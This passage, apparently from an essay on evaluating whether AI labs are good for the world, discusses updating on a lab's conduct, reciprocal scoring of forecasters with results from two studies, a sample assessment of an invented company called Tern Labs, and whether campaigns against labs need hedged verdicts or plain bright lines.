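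Suppose someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab is net good asks whether it will hold back a finished model for three months without an accident forcing it to. They think the chance is 60 percent if the lab is net good and 30 percent if it is net bad. Their estimate that the lab is net good would rise to 67 percent if it held the model back and fall to 36 percent if it didn't, an average squared change of about 0.023. In the earlier example of a lab that lowered the risk to 10 percent or raised it to 15, learning whether humanity survived gave an average squared change of only 0.0014. By this measure, they would learn about 16 times as much from the lab's conduct as from the final outcome, and they would learn it while it could still affect a decision.

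The 60 and 30 percent are guesses, though, and someone who dislikes the lab could choose numbers that make every answer count against it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose testing how well forecasters can predict one another's judgments, including how informative they think a question is. Such a test would expose an author whose numbers no other careful forecaster would have expected, though it wouldn't prove the numbers right.

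### Predicting each other's predictions

Reciprocal scoring applies this idea to questions that may never have an answer. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if the forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

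Forecasters could also converge on a different answer. If they were asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all enter zero and collect the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that this fails if the forecasters know that at least one of them will do the research properly and that anyone who does will reach much the same answer, because the others then have to do the research too in order to match that person.

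The first of two tests used questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, the 1,284 participants, all recruited online, forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and COVID-19 cases in India. One randomly chosen group could win $100 for being closest to the truth, and another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. In a third group, the winners were drawn by lot.

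| Group | People | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for matching the truth | 423 | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 |
| Prize by lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

The first two groups did about equally well, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which scored the whole range each person gave instead of just the middle, those predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the truth (−0.51 against −0.61). This is good evidence that the method makes people try. But the panel was trying to match reality, and neither the panel nor the people predicting it can do that when the question is about a world without OpenAI.

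The second test came closer to that. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths as things stood and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The two teams ranked the policies for 2020 in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 that year.

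The forecasters' agreement didn't make them right. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Nobody can check the policy estimates directly. Later studies supported the low ranking for contact tracing, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

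Karger and colleagues suggest using the method for disputes about what would have happened if policymakers had chosen differently. Two panels could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, then estimate it again supposing nobody had founded OpenAI. The panels would need people from outside the community that has argued about these labs for a decade, because two halves of one community would agree for the wrong reasons.

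Confidential evidence is a bigger obstacle. Forecasters have a reason to ignore anything they know that the other group doesn't. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find any useful fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 percent. This argument applies to an obscure article in a foreign language but not to documents that a company keeps confidential, such as the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Reciprocal scoring could therefore fairly summarize what the public record implies, but could do little beyond that.

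### A model report

Here is how an assessor might report on Tern Labs, an invented company.

> **Was founding Tern Labs good for the world? Evidence to 30 November 2026**
>
> Founding Tern in 2022 probably made an AI catastrophe slightly more likely, but the evidence is weak. The assessor's credence that it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 2050 is 40 percent. Her mean estimate is that it raised the risk by 0.3 percentage points, and she is 80 percent sure that the true effect lies between a reduction of 2 points and an increase of 4. She is comparing the actual world with one in which Tern's founders stayed with their previous employer and half of its investors' money went to other AI companies. Her confidence in the evidence is low because Tern keeps the test scores of its unreleased models secret and only one rival's plans from 2022 are public. The verdict also depends heavily on how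 hard alignment is. She will raise her credence to 50 percent if, by June 2027, Tern holds back a finished model for three months although no accident has forced it to. She will lower it to 30 percent if Tern releases a model that fails the company's own safety tests. She gives each event a 15 percent chance and expects to stay at 40 percent if neither happens. She owns no shares in AI companies, but Tern turned her down for a job in 2024, and a group that campaigns for a pause pays part of her salary. The verdict does not cover Tern's conduct, which she thinks is better than that of its main rivals. She will review it on 30 June 2027.

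She would attach her working:

| Alignment difficulty | Her credence in it | Chance that Tern lowered the risk | Average change in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 30% | +0.2 |
| Intermediate | 40% | 65% | −0.8 |
| Very hard | 30% | 15% | +2.0 |
| Overall | | 40% | +0.3 |

Readers who disagree with her about alignment can substitute their own probabilities. Someone who gives 60 percent to the intermediate case and 20 percent to each of the others gets a 48 percent chance that Tern helped and an average effect close to zero. That reader may still agree with the assessor on everything about Tern.

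Her two tests also give her credence a 15 percent chance of rising by ten points and the same chance of falling by ten, so she expects no change on average.

### Do hedged verdicts let labs off?

Tern's press office could announce that an independent assessor saw a 40 percent chance that the company had made the world safer. Critics of the labs have reason to worry about this, because companies do quote only the part of a finding that favors them.

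But we can blame founders without being certain that they did harm. If they took a 60 percent chance of making a catastrophe more likely, on behalf of people who never agreed to it, they deserve serious blame even if everything turns out well, just as a drunk driver does after getting home without hitting anyone. Doubt about the founding doesn't excuse later conduct either. If Tern breaks a promise, people can say so flatly without knowing what the world would have been like without the company.

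Vague hedges put much less pressure on labs than numerical ones do. Nothing OpenAI did after January 2023 could have contradicted Karnofsky's view that the matter was "highly debatable". But Tern and everyone else know which release would lower Tern's score by ten points.

### Doesn't a campaign need something plainer?

Elmore thinks "we have to draw clear bright lines". Many people feel unable to oppose the AI industry unless all of it is bad, so one company with a good reputation protects the others. If campaigners stopped Anthropic's rivals but spared Anthropic, they would have won the race for it.

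This is a good argument for opposing every company that is trying to build superintelligence, and it doesn't depend on whether founding Anthropic did more good than harm. Elmore's basic claim is that nobody should build superintelligence without public consent and a scientific consensus that it is safe. A person can believe that and also believe that founding Anthropic slightly lowered the risk, because a careful builder may be better than a careless one even if nobody should be building it. The campaign can state its demand in one sentence, without probabilities. Elmore needs more evidence for the further claim that Anthropic is arguably the worst of the companies, because that requires comparing it with the others.

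The November statement took the plain approach, and more than 1,000 people who disagree about much else were able to sign it. As Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) points out, the statement is an accusation about the company's stance, not a technical test of its models. A short verdict on conduct like this doesn't need a baseline, but it does need a standard. Readers who don't know what a safe AI company would have to do can't tell whether a six-week delay in training brings Anthropic any closer to being one. The organisers could keep their sentence as it is and publish that standard underneath.
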